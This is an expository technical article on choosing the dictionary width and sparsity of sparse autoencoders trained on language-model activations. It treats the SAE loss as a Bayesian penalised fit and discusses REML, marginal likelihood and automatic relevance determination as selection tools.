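# Choosing dictionary width and sparsity for sparse autoencoders by statistical model selection

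## Sparse autoencoders and how their width and sparsity are chosen today

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token (a word or word fragment), a layer of the larger model computes a vector of numbers called activations. The SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. Researchers then inspect each direction, hoping it stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog.

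Anyone training an SAE has to choose its width and sparsity. The width, m, is the number of directions in the dictionary. The sparsity is how few of them may be active at once, which practitioners report as L0, the average number active per token. Statisticians make similar choices when they decide how much to smooth a curve or how many components to fit, and their standard tools include marginal likelihood, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), effective degrees of freedom and information criteria. People training SAEs mostly rely on habit, computing budgets and plots instead. Whether the statistical tools could do better depends on how an SAE works and what people want from it.

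### From neurons to dictionaries

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a team at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is the wrong unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents. A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

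Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable. For example, two features that are each zero most of the time and positive otherwise can be stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads f₁ from the positive part of h and f₂ from the negative part makes an error only when both features are on. If each is on independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², and the share of variance lost shrinks roughly in proportion to p. A linear decoder recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the two are.

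Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network could keep its features perpendicular and merely rotate them away from the neuron axes, and every neuron would still mix several features. Work in 2026 further weakened the case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) attributed the classic examples of polysemantic neurons in image models to poor architecture and weak tools, and estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,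 2026) also found that most neurons have one dominant function, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

These results concern MLP neurons, but most SAEs are trained on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, because the need to compress is much greater there. So the recent work may make dictionaries unnecessary for MLP layers, but researchers still have to choose width and sparsity for SAEs on the residual stream.

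### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation vector x, of dimension d, into a code z with m entries, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

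The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, also called an atom, and b_pre is a constant offset. An entry of z together with its atom makes up a latent. Researchers use the separate word because a latent may or may not match one of the network's own features. Usually m is much larger than d, so many different codes could rebuild the same x, and the training loss has to favour the sparse ones:

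$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the entries of z.

### Four ways of imposing sparsity

The penalty just given is the L1 penalty, and λ is the number to set. Besides switching off weak latents, the penalty makes every active latent too small by the same amount. For one latent whose atom has length 1 and whose correct value is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. Training could also reduce the penalty without making z sparser, because halving z while doubling the length of the atom halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, trainers hold the atoms at length 1 or multiply each entry of z in the penalty by the length of its atom.

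Because λ has no natural scale, practitioners tend to adjust it until L0, the average number of active latents, reaches a value they like. In a typical case, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) fixed the width at 4d and, of the λ values tried, kept the one that brought L0 closest to 50. One part of a robot model needed a separate λ for each layer, because a single value gave very different sparsity across layers.

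TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero. The user chooses k, and L0 equals k for every token. BatchTopK, a variant that Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced in 2024, keeps the B × k largest entries across a batch of B tokens. The user still chooses k, but it is now the average number of active latents per token, so a complicated token can have more than a simple one.

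JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, pass values above it unchanged and set the others to zero. The penalty is λ times the count of active latents, written ‖z‖₀, in place of their sum. For the single latent above, the best solution is now to keep z = a whenever a² exceeds λ and to drop it otherwise, which removes the shrinkage. The count jumps from one whole number to the next, so training needs approximate gradients. In its plain form JumpReLU again leaves the user to set λ. For Google's suite of SAEs on its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the plain count with a quadratic term around a target L*:

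$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^{*}}\,\big(\|z\|_0 - L^{*}\big)^2$$

The user then sets the desired L0 directly. All four methods therefore require someone to choose the number of active latents, either explicitly or through λ.

### Budgets and scaling laws

Researchers usually start with the width their computing budget allows. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. They found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as m to the power 0.65, where m is the width. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the compute per token grows in proportion to m, so doubling the width about triples the total training compute.

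They also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error at convergence, measured relative to the error of always predicting the average activation. With m for the width, it reads:

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The second term is a floor that remains at any width, about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512. The first term falls as the dictionary widens, and it falls faster when more latents are active. Doubling m lowers it by about 11% at k = 32 and about 18% at k = 512. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could be one reason for the floor.

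The formula is hard to use for choosing m and k because it has no minimum. The error falls with every increase in m and, for dictionaries of more than about 500 latents, with every increase in k within the range of small k where the law holds. The formula can therefore predict how much a wider dictionary would reduce the error, but not whether a dictionary is wide enough. Gao and colleagues themselves called comparisons of error across widths "arguably unprincipled", since a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. The evidence is also limited to a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes.

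### Plots, benchmarks and released suites

SAE papers usually fix the width, train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction quality against L0. Quality can mean explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, or the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The two measures can give different results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 on Qwen3-1.7B made little difference to explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

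Such a plot can show that one training method beats another at equal L0, but it gives no reason to choose any particular point on the curve. Experiments with known features suggest that the wrong dictionary can even look better on it. In the plots of McDougall and colleagues, higher L0 and greater width both improved performance without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. Taken literally, this would mean making both as large as possible.

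The benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. One tests whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it is active. Another tests whether editing latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French. Lower L0 often improved the descriptions, while higher L0 improved reconstruction and this kind of editing. Some measures of how cleanly concepts separate were best at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and descriptions but made most SAE types worse at isolating concepts, perhaps because wide dictionaries split one concept over several latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the scores into one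 because any weighting would be arbitrary, so the benchmark can guide a user who already knows which task matters.

The suites that companies released in 2025 and 2026 sit mostly within or near that range.

| Suite | Method | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, all layers | JumpReLU | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2, four layers per model | JumpReLU | 16k to 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| Qwen-Scope, dense models | TopK | 32K to 80K (16 times d) | 50, 100 |
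| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts models | TopK | 32K, 128K (16 and 64 times d) | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | JumpReLU | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 |

Alibaba's Qwen team made Qwen-Scope, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and He and colleagues made the Qwen3-Instruct suite. For the mixture-of-experts models in Qwen-Scope, the narrow dictionary always has k = 50 and the wide one k = 100, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the model cards for Gemma Scope 2 give ranges for L0 rather than single values: roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, which trains several nested widths at once, so one must choose a list of widths instead of a single width.

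The settings barely depend on the model being studied. Gemma Scope 2 uses the same widths and L0 targets for models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Yet Gao and colleagues found that at fixed k, larger models need more latents to reach the same error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model must keep about twenty times as many neurons active on each token as the smallest to leave its predictions almost unchanged. This figure is for neurons, not latents, so it does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders, but it gives some reason to doubt that one L0 suits models of every size.

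Some researchers choose width and sparsity by training SAEs at several settings and comparing them. *CADENCE* (2026), a study of a model that reads electrocardiograms, tried four widths and four values of k. At k = 128, making the dictionary eight times wider raised explained variance only from 0.966 to 0.969. The share of dead latents, which never activate, rose from 21% at 8,192 latents to 70% at 32,768. The study settled on 8,192 latents and k = 128, where 459 latents each matched a single clinical condition. The next width up had 458 such latents, so the two widths differed mainly in their share of dead latents. Selecting by reconstruction error alone would have led to a wider dictionary.

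### The dictionary that memorises

Reconstruction error can be misleading even when it is zero. A dictionary of N atoms can exactly reconstruct N training activation vectors if no two point in the same direction. Each atom is one of the vectors scaled to length 1, the encoder uses the same directions with no offsets, and k = 1. The encoder takes the dot product of a training vector x with each atom and keeps the largest. No product can exceed the length of x, and only the atom made from x attains it. The encoder therefore selects that atom, with the length of x as its coefficient, and the decoder returns x without error.

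An SAE with one atom for each training vector has an L0 of 1 and explains all the variance in the training data, so no other SAE can beat it on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction. But it reveals nothing about the network, because each atom only identifies one training vector. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both mention the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent, whose atoms cover the space so densely that it also reconstructs new activations correctly. Such a dictionary is optimal under any rule that rewards low error and low L0 but doesn't penalize width.

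### Three aims a selection rule might serve

The problem with the memorising dictionary depends on what the SAE is for. One aim is to reconstruct activations from tokens the SAE has never seen. This is the easiest aim to check, since it takes only held-out data. The finite memorising dictionary fails because, in thousands of dimensions, a new vector rarely lies close to an old one. The infinitely wide version would pass, but nobody could train it.

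Another aim is to recover the features that the network uses, which requires more than accurate prediction. Some features may have several dimensions, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can lower its error by covering the circle with more latents without finding any new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show in a theoretical model that an SAE can therefore learn far fewer features than it has latents, though whether real SAEs behave this way remains an open question. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so evidence that an SAE has recovered them is always indirect.

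The remaining aim is to explain the activations as briefly as possible, counting both the dictionary and the code for each token. The memorising dictionary gives each token a short code, but the full explanation is long because the dictionary is as large as the data. Brevity can also conflict with recovering the network's features. Suppose the network represents both "pig" and "mammal". An accurate code for a pig needs two active latents. An SAE can use just one by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs", but this misrepresents the network's features.

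The information criterion AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. The related criterion BIC selects the true model under suitable conditions and with enough data, if that model is among the candidates, which is closer to the goal of recovering a network's features. Description length is the number of bits needed to encode the data, including the bits for the dictionary. The three often give similar answers in simple regression problems, but the SAE width that predicts best may not be the one that finds the network's features.

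## The statistical model behind a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's loss adds a charge for complexity to a squared error. Statisticians have long fitted models with losses of this form, and they often let the data determine the size of the charge. When they smooth a curve through noisy points, for example, the loss includes a charge for wiggliness, and REML can set its weight. The case for treating SAEs in the same way has five premises:

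1. An SAE is a penalised fit, which minimises misfit plus a penalty or misfit under a constraint.
2. A penalty is equivalent to a prior, a probability distribution for the unknowns before anyone sees the data.
3. Given a prior, the data can determine the strength of the penalty.
4. The resulting model is close enough to how activations really vary.
5. A good statistical model of the activations is what interpretability needs.

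The first three premises are enough to calculate λ, but the value is useful only if the other two also hold. The first two premises are mostly algebra, though they describe an idealised SAE.

### From penalty to prior

Suppose that each activation vector, after subtracting the offset b_pre, equals Dz + ε. Here D is the dictionary, z is the code, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. Suppose also that the entries of z independently follow an exponential distribution with mean b, whose density is (1/b)e^(−z/b) for z ≥ 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given x is proportional to the probability of x given the code times the prior probability of the code. Taking the negative logarithm gives

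$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{b}\sum_j z_j + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't change which code minimises the expression, and it yields the L1 loss:

$$\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}$$

The code that minimises the L1 loss is therefore the most probable code under this model, or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The L1 penalty makes each active latent too small by λ/2, which equals σ²/b in this model, so shrinkage is stronger when the noise is larger or the codes are typically smaller.

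Smoothing uses a Gaussian prior instead. If each z has mean zero and variance τ², the same steps give

$$\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

A Gaussian prior on the coefficients gives ridge regression. *Spike and slab variable selection* gives a more general form, in which each coefficient has its own prior variance and its penalty is the noise variance divided by that prior variance. In the Gaussian case, λ is a ratio of two variances, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. With an L1 penalty, λ does depend on that scale, because doubling the activations quadruples the noise variance σ² but only doubles the Laplace prior's scale b, so λ doubles. This may be one reason why a λ that works for one layer gives a very different sparsity in another.

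### Mixed models and SAEs

A mixed model contains both fixed and random effects. In a model of exam scores, the overall average might be a fixed effect, meaning an unknown constant. Each school's departure from that average might be a random effect, meaning it has a probability distribution whose variance the analyst estimates. The terms of a mixed model have counterparts in an SAE.

| Mixed model | SAE | Difference |
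|---|---|---|
| Group, such as a school | Token | Neighbouring tokens are related |
| Random effects | Code z | Training picks one code per token and doesn't average over the alternatives |
| Known design matrix | Dictionary D, a set of fixed but unknown loadings | Training has to estimate D |
| Fixed effects | Offset b_pre | None of importance |
| Residual variance σ² | Mean squared reconstruction error per coordinate | The error is lack of fit, without measurement noise |
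| Random-effect variance τ² | b², the variance of an exponential code | Most real codes are exactly zero |
| Variance ratio σ²/τ² | λ = 2σ²/b | λ depends on the scale of the activations |
| Predicted random effects | Encoder output | The encoder only approximates the best code |

The largest difference is that the dictionary is unknown. With exam scores, the analyst knows which pupil attends which school, but an SAE has to learn how the codes combine into activations. This makes it closer to factor analysis, which also estimates the weights, called loadings, that link hidden factors to observations. An SAE also fits thousands of codes for every token, which biases the estimate of σ² downwards.

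### An exponential prior doesn't describe sparse codes

An exponential prior leads to the L1 penalty, but using an L1 penalty doesn't require assuming that the codes are exponential. In *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) proved that independent draws from a Laplace distribution, the two-sided version of the exponential, are too evenly spread for any sparse approximation to work well. They used this result to argue against the belief that L1 methods recover sparse signals because the signals follow a Laplace distribution. By their formula, the largest 50 of 16,384 such draws account for only about 7% of the total sum of squares, whereas the 50 active latents in an SAE account for all of it.

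This matters when estimating λ. Suppose, for illustration, that an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active on each token with an average value of 5, and that σ² is 0.2. The average of z over all latents is about 0.015. Using that as b gives a shrinkage σ²/b of about 13, enough to switch off most of the active latents. Averaging over active latents alone gives b = 5 and a shrinkage of 0.04, which would remove very little of the noise, since the noise along any one atom has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 because b has to describe both how often a latent is active and how large it is when active.

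Other priors shrink large values less. The prior in *Generalized double Pareto shrinkage* (2011) implies a logarithmic penalty, so the shrinkage decreases as the coefficient grows. But this prior, too, gives no probability to a code of exactly zero.

A penalised least-squares fit need not be a MAP estimate under the prior that generated the data. The MAP estimate is the peak of the posterior, the distribution of the code given x, whereas the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, point out that under Gaussian noise the posterior mean for any prior also solves a penalised least-squares problem, though generally with a penalty that corresponds to a different prior.

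In the Gaussian case, the posterior's peak (the MAP estimate) and its mean coincide, so people who smooth curves rarely need to choose between them. For other priors, the choice matters. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, studied denoising with a fixed prior. When the noise changes, the MAP estimate keeps the same penalty function and only its weight relative to the misfit changes. Liu proved that for any prior confined to a bounded region, other than a single point, no single penalty function gives the posterior mean at two noise levels. The posterior mean has a simpler problem for SAEs. The mean of a non-negative quantity is above zero unless the quantity is certain to be zero, so a posterior mean has no inactive latents.

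### The priors behind TopK and JumpReLU

A more suitable prior would model whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) derives the priors implied by the common types of SAE, and all except the L1 version have this form. Under the TopK prior, every set of k latents is equally likely to be active, and each active value independently follows a uniform distribution between zero and some upper limit. The BatchTopK prior is the same, except that the number of active latents varies around a mean of k. Under the JumpReLU prior, the number varies with no fixed mean.

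TopK therefore has no λ to estimate. Its k is a parameter of the prior, and the prior's distribution of active values is flat, so TopK has no penalty that shrinks them. Under this prior, every latent is active on the same share of tokens, k/m, but the latents of real SAEs differ widely in how often they are active. The prior also leaves out any tendency of features to occur together.

For a penalty on the number of active latents, λ follows from the same kind of calculation as before. Let each latent be active with probability π, with a value spread evenly between 0 and κ. Each active latent then adds log(κ(1 − π)/π) to the negative log prior, and multiplying by 2σ² gives

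$$\lambda = 2\sigma^2 \log\frac{\kappa(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

In the example above, π is 50/16,384. Setting κ = 10 keeps the average active value at 5 and makes λ about 3.2. A single latent stays active when a² exceeds λ, or here, when a is above 1.8. This threshold is sensible because it is about four times the noise along an atom and well below the typical active value, whereas both thresholds from the exponential prior were useless.

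Under this formula, however, the most probable code depends on the units used to measure the activations, because κ is a length. Averaging over codes avoids this problem.

### Independence between tokens

The SAE loss adds up the penalties of separate tokens, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of priors. Lubana and colleagues point out that this treats the codes of different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. In their tests on language models, however, the activations of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. Some of that comes from the number of vectors alone, since 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions (the size used by Gemma-2-2B) would capture about 22%. They also found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, which is hard to reconcile with using the same k at every position.

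Image models have the same problem in two dimensions. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) note that shuffling an image's patches along with their codes does not change the SAE loss. But in the vision model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. They replaced the independence prior with one in which part of the code tends to be similar between neighbours. On synthetic data with spatial structure, their version recovered the known concepts better in an average of 96% of matched comparisons. On DINOv2 with TopK, a score for how well latents detect labelled objects rose from 57.5 to 65.4.

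The new prior usually made reconstruction worse. On the synthetic data, it explained less variance in every comparison for three of the four SAE types, but more in every comparison for JumpReLU. A more realistic prior can therefore lead to better features, but someone choosing between the two models by reconstruction error would often have rejected it.

Fitted codes can be dependent across tokens even when the prior treats them as independent. Each token supplies d numbers, and if these are clear evidence that the same latent is active on two neighbouring tokens, the fit will reflect that. The independence assumption is a bigger problem when comparing models, because a likelihood that multiplies over tokens counts closely related tokens as separate evidence. This makes the difference between two dictionaries look more certain than it is.

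### Lack of fit in place of noise

The derivation of λ also assumed that activations contain noise, but they have none apart from rounding error. A language model computes the same vectors each time it processes the same text. The term ε instead contains whatever the dictionary misses, such as rare features or structure that no sum of a few directions can express.

One can reply that the randomness lies in the choice of text. Reconstruction errors vary from token to token, and σ² can describe that variation even though each error is a deterministic function of the input. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with BeFOND, an SAE built as an explicit probability model. BeFOND has a separate noise variance for each coordinate, and training moves each variance towards that coordinate's expected squared error.

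So σ² can be estimated, but it now measures lack of fit, which depends on the dictionary, rather than the noise of a measuring instrument, which is the same whatever model the analyst fits. By the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, going from 16,384 latents to about a million at k = 32 lowers the error by roughly 30%. Since λ is proportional to σ², a penalty estimated at one width is right only for that width. And because the leftover error still contains structure, more data can keep justifying additional atoms, which would eventually stop if the error were pure noise.

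### An encoder that approximates

Treating an SAE as a penalised fit assumes that each token gets the code that minimises the loss. In practice the encoder computes a code in one pass, and that code is usually not the best one. The difference is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have such a gap, even where the sparse code is recoverable in principle. The encoder's input has only d dimensions, so its linear outputs vary in at most d dimensions, which is too few to match every sparse code.

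Vafaii and colleagues proved a related result for latents that are either on or off. If a latent's atom partly overlaps another atom, no function of a single projection of x gives the exact probability that the latent is active. In their example, rain or a sprinkler could have wet a lawn. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn looks the same. An encoder that computes each latent from a single projection of x can't make this adjustment in general. The result doesn't cover TopK, where each latent's activity depends on all the others.

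Iterative methods can search for a better code while keeping the dictionary fixed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, measuring what share of the language model's predictive performance remained when reconstructions replaced the activations. For the most compressed dictionaries, the search raised this share by 0.073 and 0.118, closing most of the gap to larger dictionaries. The search processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

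However, better codes don't make up for a poor dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) used synthetic data with known features and tested combinations of features that were absent from training. Iterative search recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but it failed with the dictionary an SAE had learned, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. The two studies are compatible because this one measured the recovery of known features, while the other measured how well reconstructions preserve predictions.

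BeFOND drops the encoder. It learns from the data how often each latent is active, so the user doesn't have to set k but must still choose the width and the weight on the prior. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,000 latents, it scored 0.827 on a test of editing one attribute without disturbing others, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. This is the best evidence so far that a fully probabilistic SAE is practical. It is weaker evidence that the probability model explains the higher score, because another iterative probabilistic method, which used a conventional optimiser for the dictionary, scored only 0.685.

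### Lengths and directions of atoms

Training can lower the L1 penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking z, and the probability model allows the same rescaling. Doubling every atom while halving z and b leaves the distribution of x unchanged, so no amount of data can determine b and the atom lengths separately.

The scale of feature activations is usually set by convention. O'Neill and colleagues fix the lengths of the decoder vectors, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) weights the penalty by those lengths. Under either convention, a single λ implies that every feature has the same typical size.

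Even with the lengths fixed, one can't estimate b by choosing the codes and b together to maximise their joint probability. If every code is zero, the prior density grows without limit as b approaches zero, while the misfit stays finite. Averaging over the codes avoids this problem.

The directions of the atoms are harder to determine. Under a Gaussian prior, x has covariance τ²DDᵀ + σ²I. If Q is any rotation of the m code dimensions, replacing D by DQ leaves this covariance, and therefore the distribution of x, unchanged. The Gaussian prior makes the calculations easy, but the data cannot then identify the directions, and finding them is the reason for training an SAE. A sparse prior can remove this ambiguity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary, but these results do not guarantee that training will find it.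 *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases with known features in which an SAE reaches almost zero reconstruction error without recovering any of them.

### What statisticians propose for interpretability

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, includes a section on interpreting neural networks. It mentions SAEs as a way to break activations into more meaningful parts, but does not propose how to choose their width or sparsity. Its main criticism is that researchers do not agree on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or likely to generalise.

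They suggest measuring the "variance explained" by a proposed circuit (a small set of model components that together produce some behaviour), as R² does in regression, or how much information the circuit captures about the model's decisions. To find circuits automatically, they propose sparse regression with penalties on whole groups of neurons, graphical models and Bayesian methods for learning which components interact. They also warn that many findings rest on a few examples. Anyone who screens thousands of neurons will find some that appear meaningful by chance, so they recommend developing corrections for multiple testing. Inspecting thousands of latents carries the same risk, however the width was chosen.

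## Choosing by marginal likelihood

Training an SAE scores one code per token, the one that the encoder picks. The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, averages over all the codes that could have produced the token's activations. For one activation vector x and a known dictionary D, it is

$$p(x \mid D) = \int p(x \mid D, z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The first factor inside the integral measures how well a code z fits x, and the second is the probability of that code before observing x. To choose between two settings, such as two values of a penalty, an analyst computes the evidence for each and chooses the setting with the higher evidence. The ratio of the two evidence values is the Bayes factor.

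Marginal likelihood penalizes complexity without an explicit penalty term. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model that can produce a wide range of activation vectors gives each a lower probability than a model with a narrow range. Extra flexibility raises the marginal likelihood only if the better fit to the observed data outweighs this reduction in probability.

### One atom with Gaussian codes

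Take a dictionary with a single atom of length 1. Its code has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ² in every coordinate. The atom affects only the component of x that lies along it, whose variance is σ² without the atom and σ² + τ² with it. Let r be the average square of that component in the data, divided by σ². Leaving out constants, the log evidence per sample is

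$$-\tfrac12\left[\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)+\frac{r}{1+\tau^2/\sigma^2}\right]$$

Without the atom, τ² is zero and the expression equals −r/2. If r is above 1, the expression is largest at τ² = (r − 1)σ², where the model's variance along the atom matches the data's, and its value there is −½(ln r + 1). Including the atom therefore gains

$$\tfrac12(r-1)-\tfrac12\ln r=\tfrac12\,(r-1-\ln r)$$

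The term ½(r − 1) is the improvement in fit, and ½ ln r is the penalty for complexity. For r = 1.5 these are 0.250 and 0.203, so the net gain is about 0.047 nats per sample. (A nat is the unit of log probability for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Over 10,000 independent samples the gain would be about 470 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the atom.

If r is 1 or less, any positive τ² lowers the evidence, so the best value is zero, which makes every code zero and removes the atom. Reconstruction error alone would never remove the atom, because a freely chosen code can cancel the whole component along it. This improves the fit by r/2 nats per sample, which is 0.5 nats even when the data are pure noise.

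The same calculation sets the penalty λ from the data. With Gaussian codes, λ is σ²/τ², which here equals 1/(r − 1). So λ is 2 when r is 1.5, and it grows without limit as r falls towards 1.

The marginal likelihood can favor an overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than the d dimensions of x, only if the prior on the codes is not Gaussian. With a Gaussian prior, the marginal likelihood depends on the dictionary D only through the covariance of x, and d atoms of suitable lengths can produce any covariance that a larger dictionary can.

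For the same data and atom, a sparse prior also makes the evidence far more sensitive to rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000 and adds 10σ along its atom when active. This raises r only to 1.1, so the Gaussian model gains about 0.0023 nats per token. A model whose latent is either off or on at that size gains about 50 nats on each active token, but loses ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because the latent is rarely on. Averaged over all tokens, the net gain is about 0.042 nats, roughly 18 times the Gaussian model's.

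### Pruning a whole dictionary

In 1992, the physicist David MacKay turned this kind of calculation into a general procedure called the evidence framework. It fits a model's parameters with the penalty strengths held fixed, then adjusts the strengths to maximise the evidence, and repeats both steps. Where the integral has no exact solution, the framework approximates the distribution of the unknowns by a Gaussian centred on the best fit.

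Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives every component of a model its own variance and estimates all the variances this way. The analyst starts with more components than necessary, and the variances of the unneeded ones shrink to zero, as in the one-atom example. A single training run can then replace a comparison of many widths.

Averaging over the codes alone is not enough to choose a width, because it doesn't rule out the dictionary that memorises its N training vectors. Picking the right atom out of N costs only ln N nats per token. Since the reconstruction is perfect, the noise variance can shrink towards zero, and the probability density at each training vector then grows like 1/σ to the power d − 1, without limit. The remedy is to average over the dictionary as well:

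$$p(X \mid m) = \int p(D)\,\prod_{n} p(x_n \mid D)\,dD$$

An atom drawn from the prior is very unlikely to point almost exactly at a training vector. As σ shrinks, this probability falls by the same power of σ, which cancels the gain in likelihood. This double average is the evidence for a width m. REML makes a related correction for fitted fixed effects, and BIC approximates the evidence from the best fit and the number of parameters.

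### Sparsity and width for image patches

The closest precedent for choosing an SAE's settings this way comes from vision science, where researchers fit sparse dictionaries to small patches of photographs as a model of the visual cortex. In *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (2007), Berkes, Turner and Sahani asked how sparse the codes should be and how many atoms the dictionary should have. They took patches of 9 × 9 pixels from 36 natural images and reduced each patch to 36 numbers.

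Their model is the linear one from the previous section, with a Student-t prior on the codes. The prior's degrees of freedom, α, control the sparsity. When α is high, the prior is close to Gaussian, and as α falls, more of the values lie near zero and a few become very large. According to the slides of their talk, *On sparsity and overcompleteness in image models*, they rescaled the prior to have variance 1 at every α, which is possible only if α is above 2.

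Computing the evidence for every combination of width and sparsity would have taken too much computation, so the search had two steps. First, automatic relevance determination (ARD) found the number of atoms at each of 20 values of the sparsity parameter α, starting from 108 atoms, three times the number of dimensions. The 20 resulting models were then compared using a more accurate estimate of the evidence.

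The ARD stage relied on variational Bayes, which replaces the true posterior of the codes and the dictionary with a simpler distribution q. For any q,

$$\ln p(X) = F(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{true posterior}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far q is from the true posterior and is never negative, so F is a lower bound on the log evidence. Berkes and colleagues call F the free energy, though many others use that name for −F. Training raises F by alternately improving q and the model.

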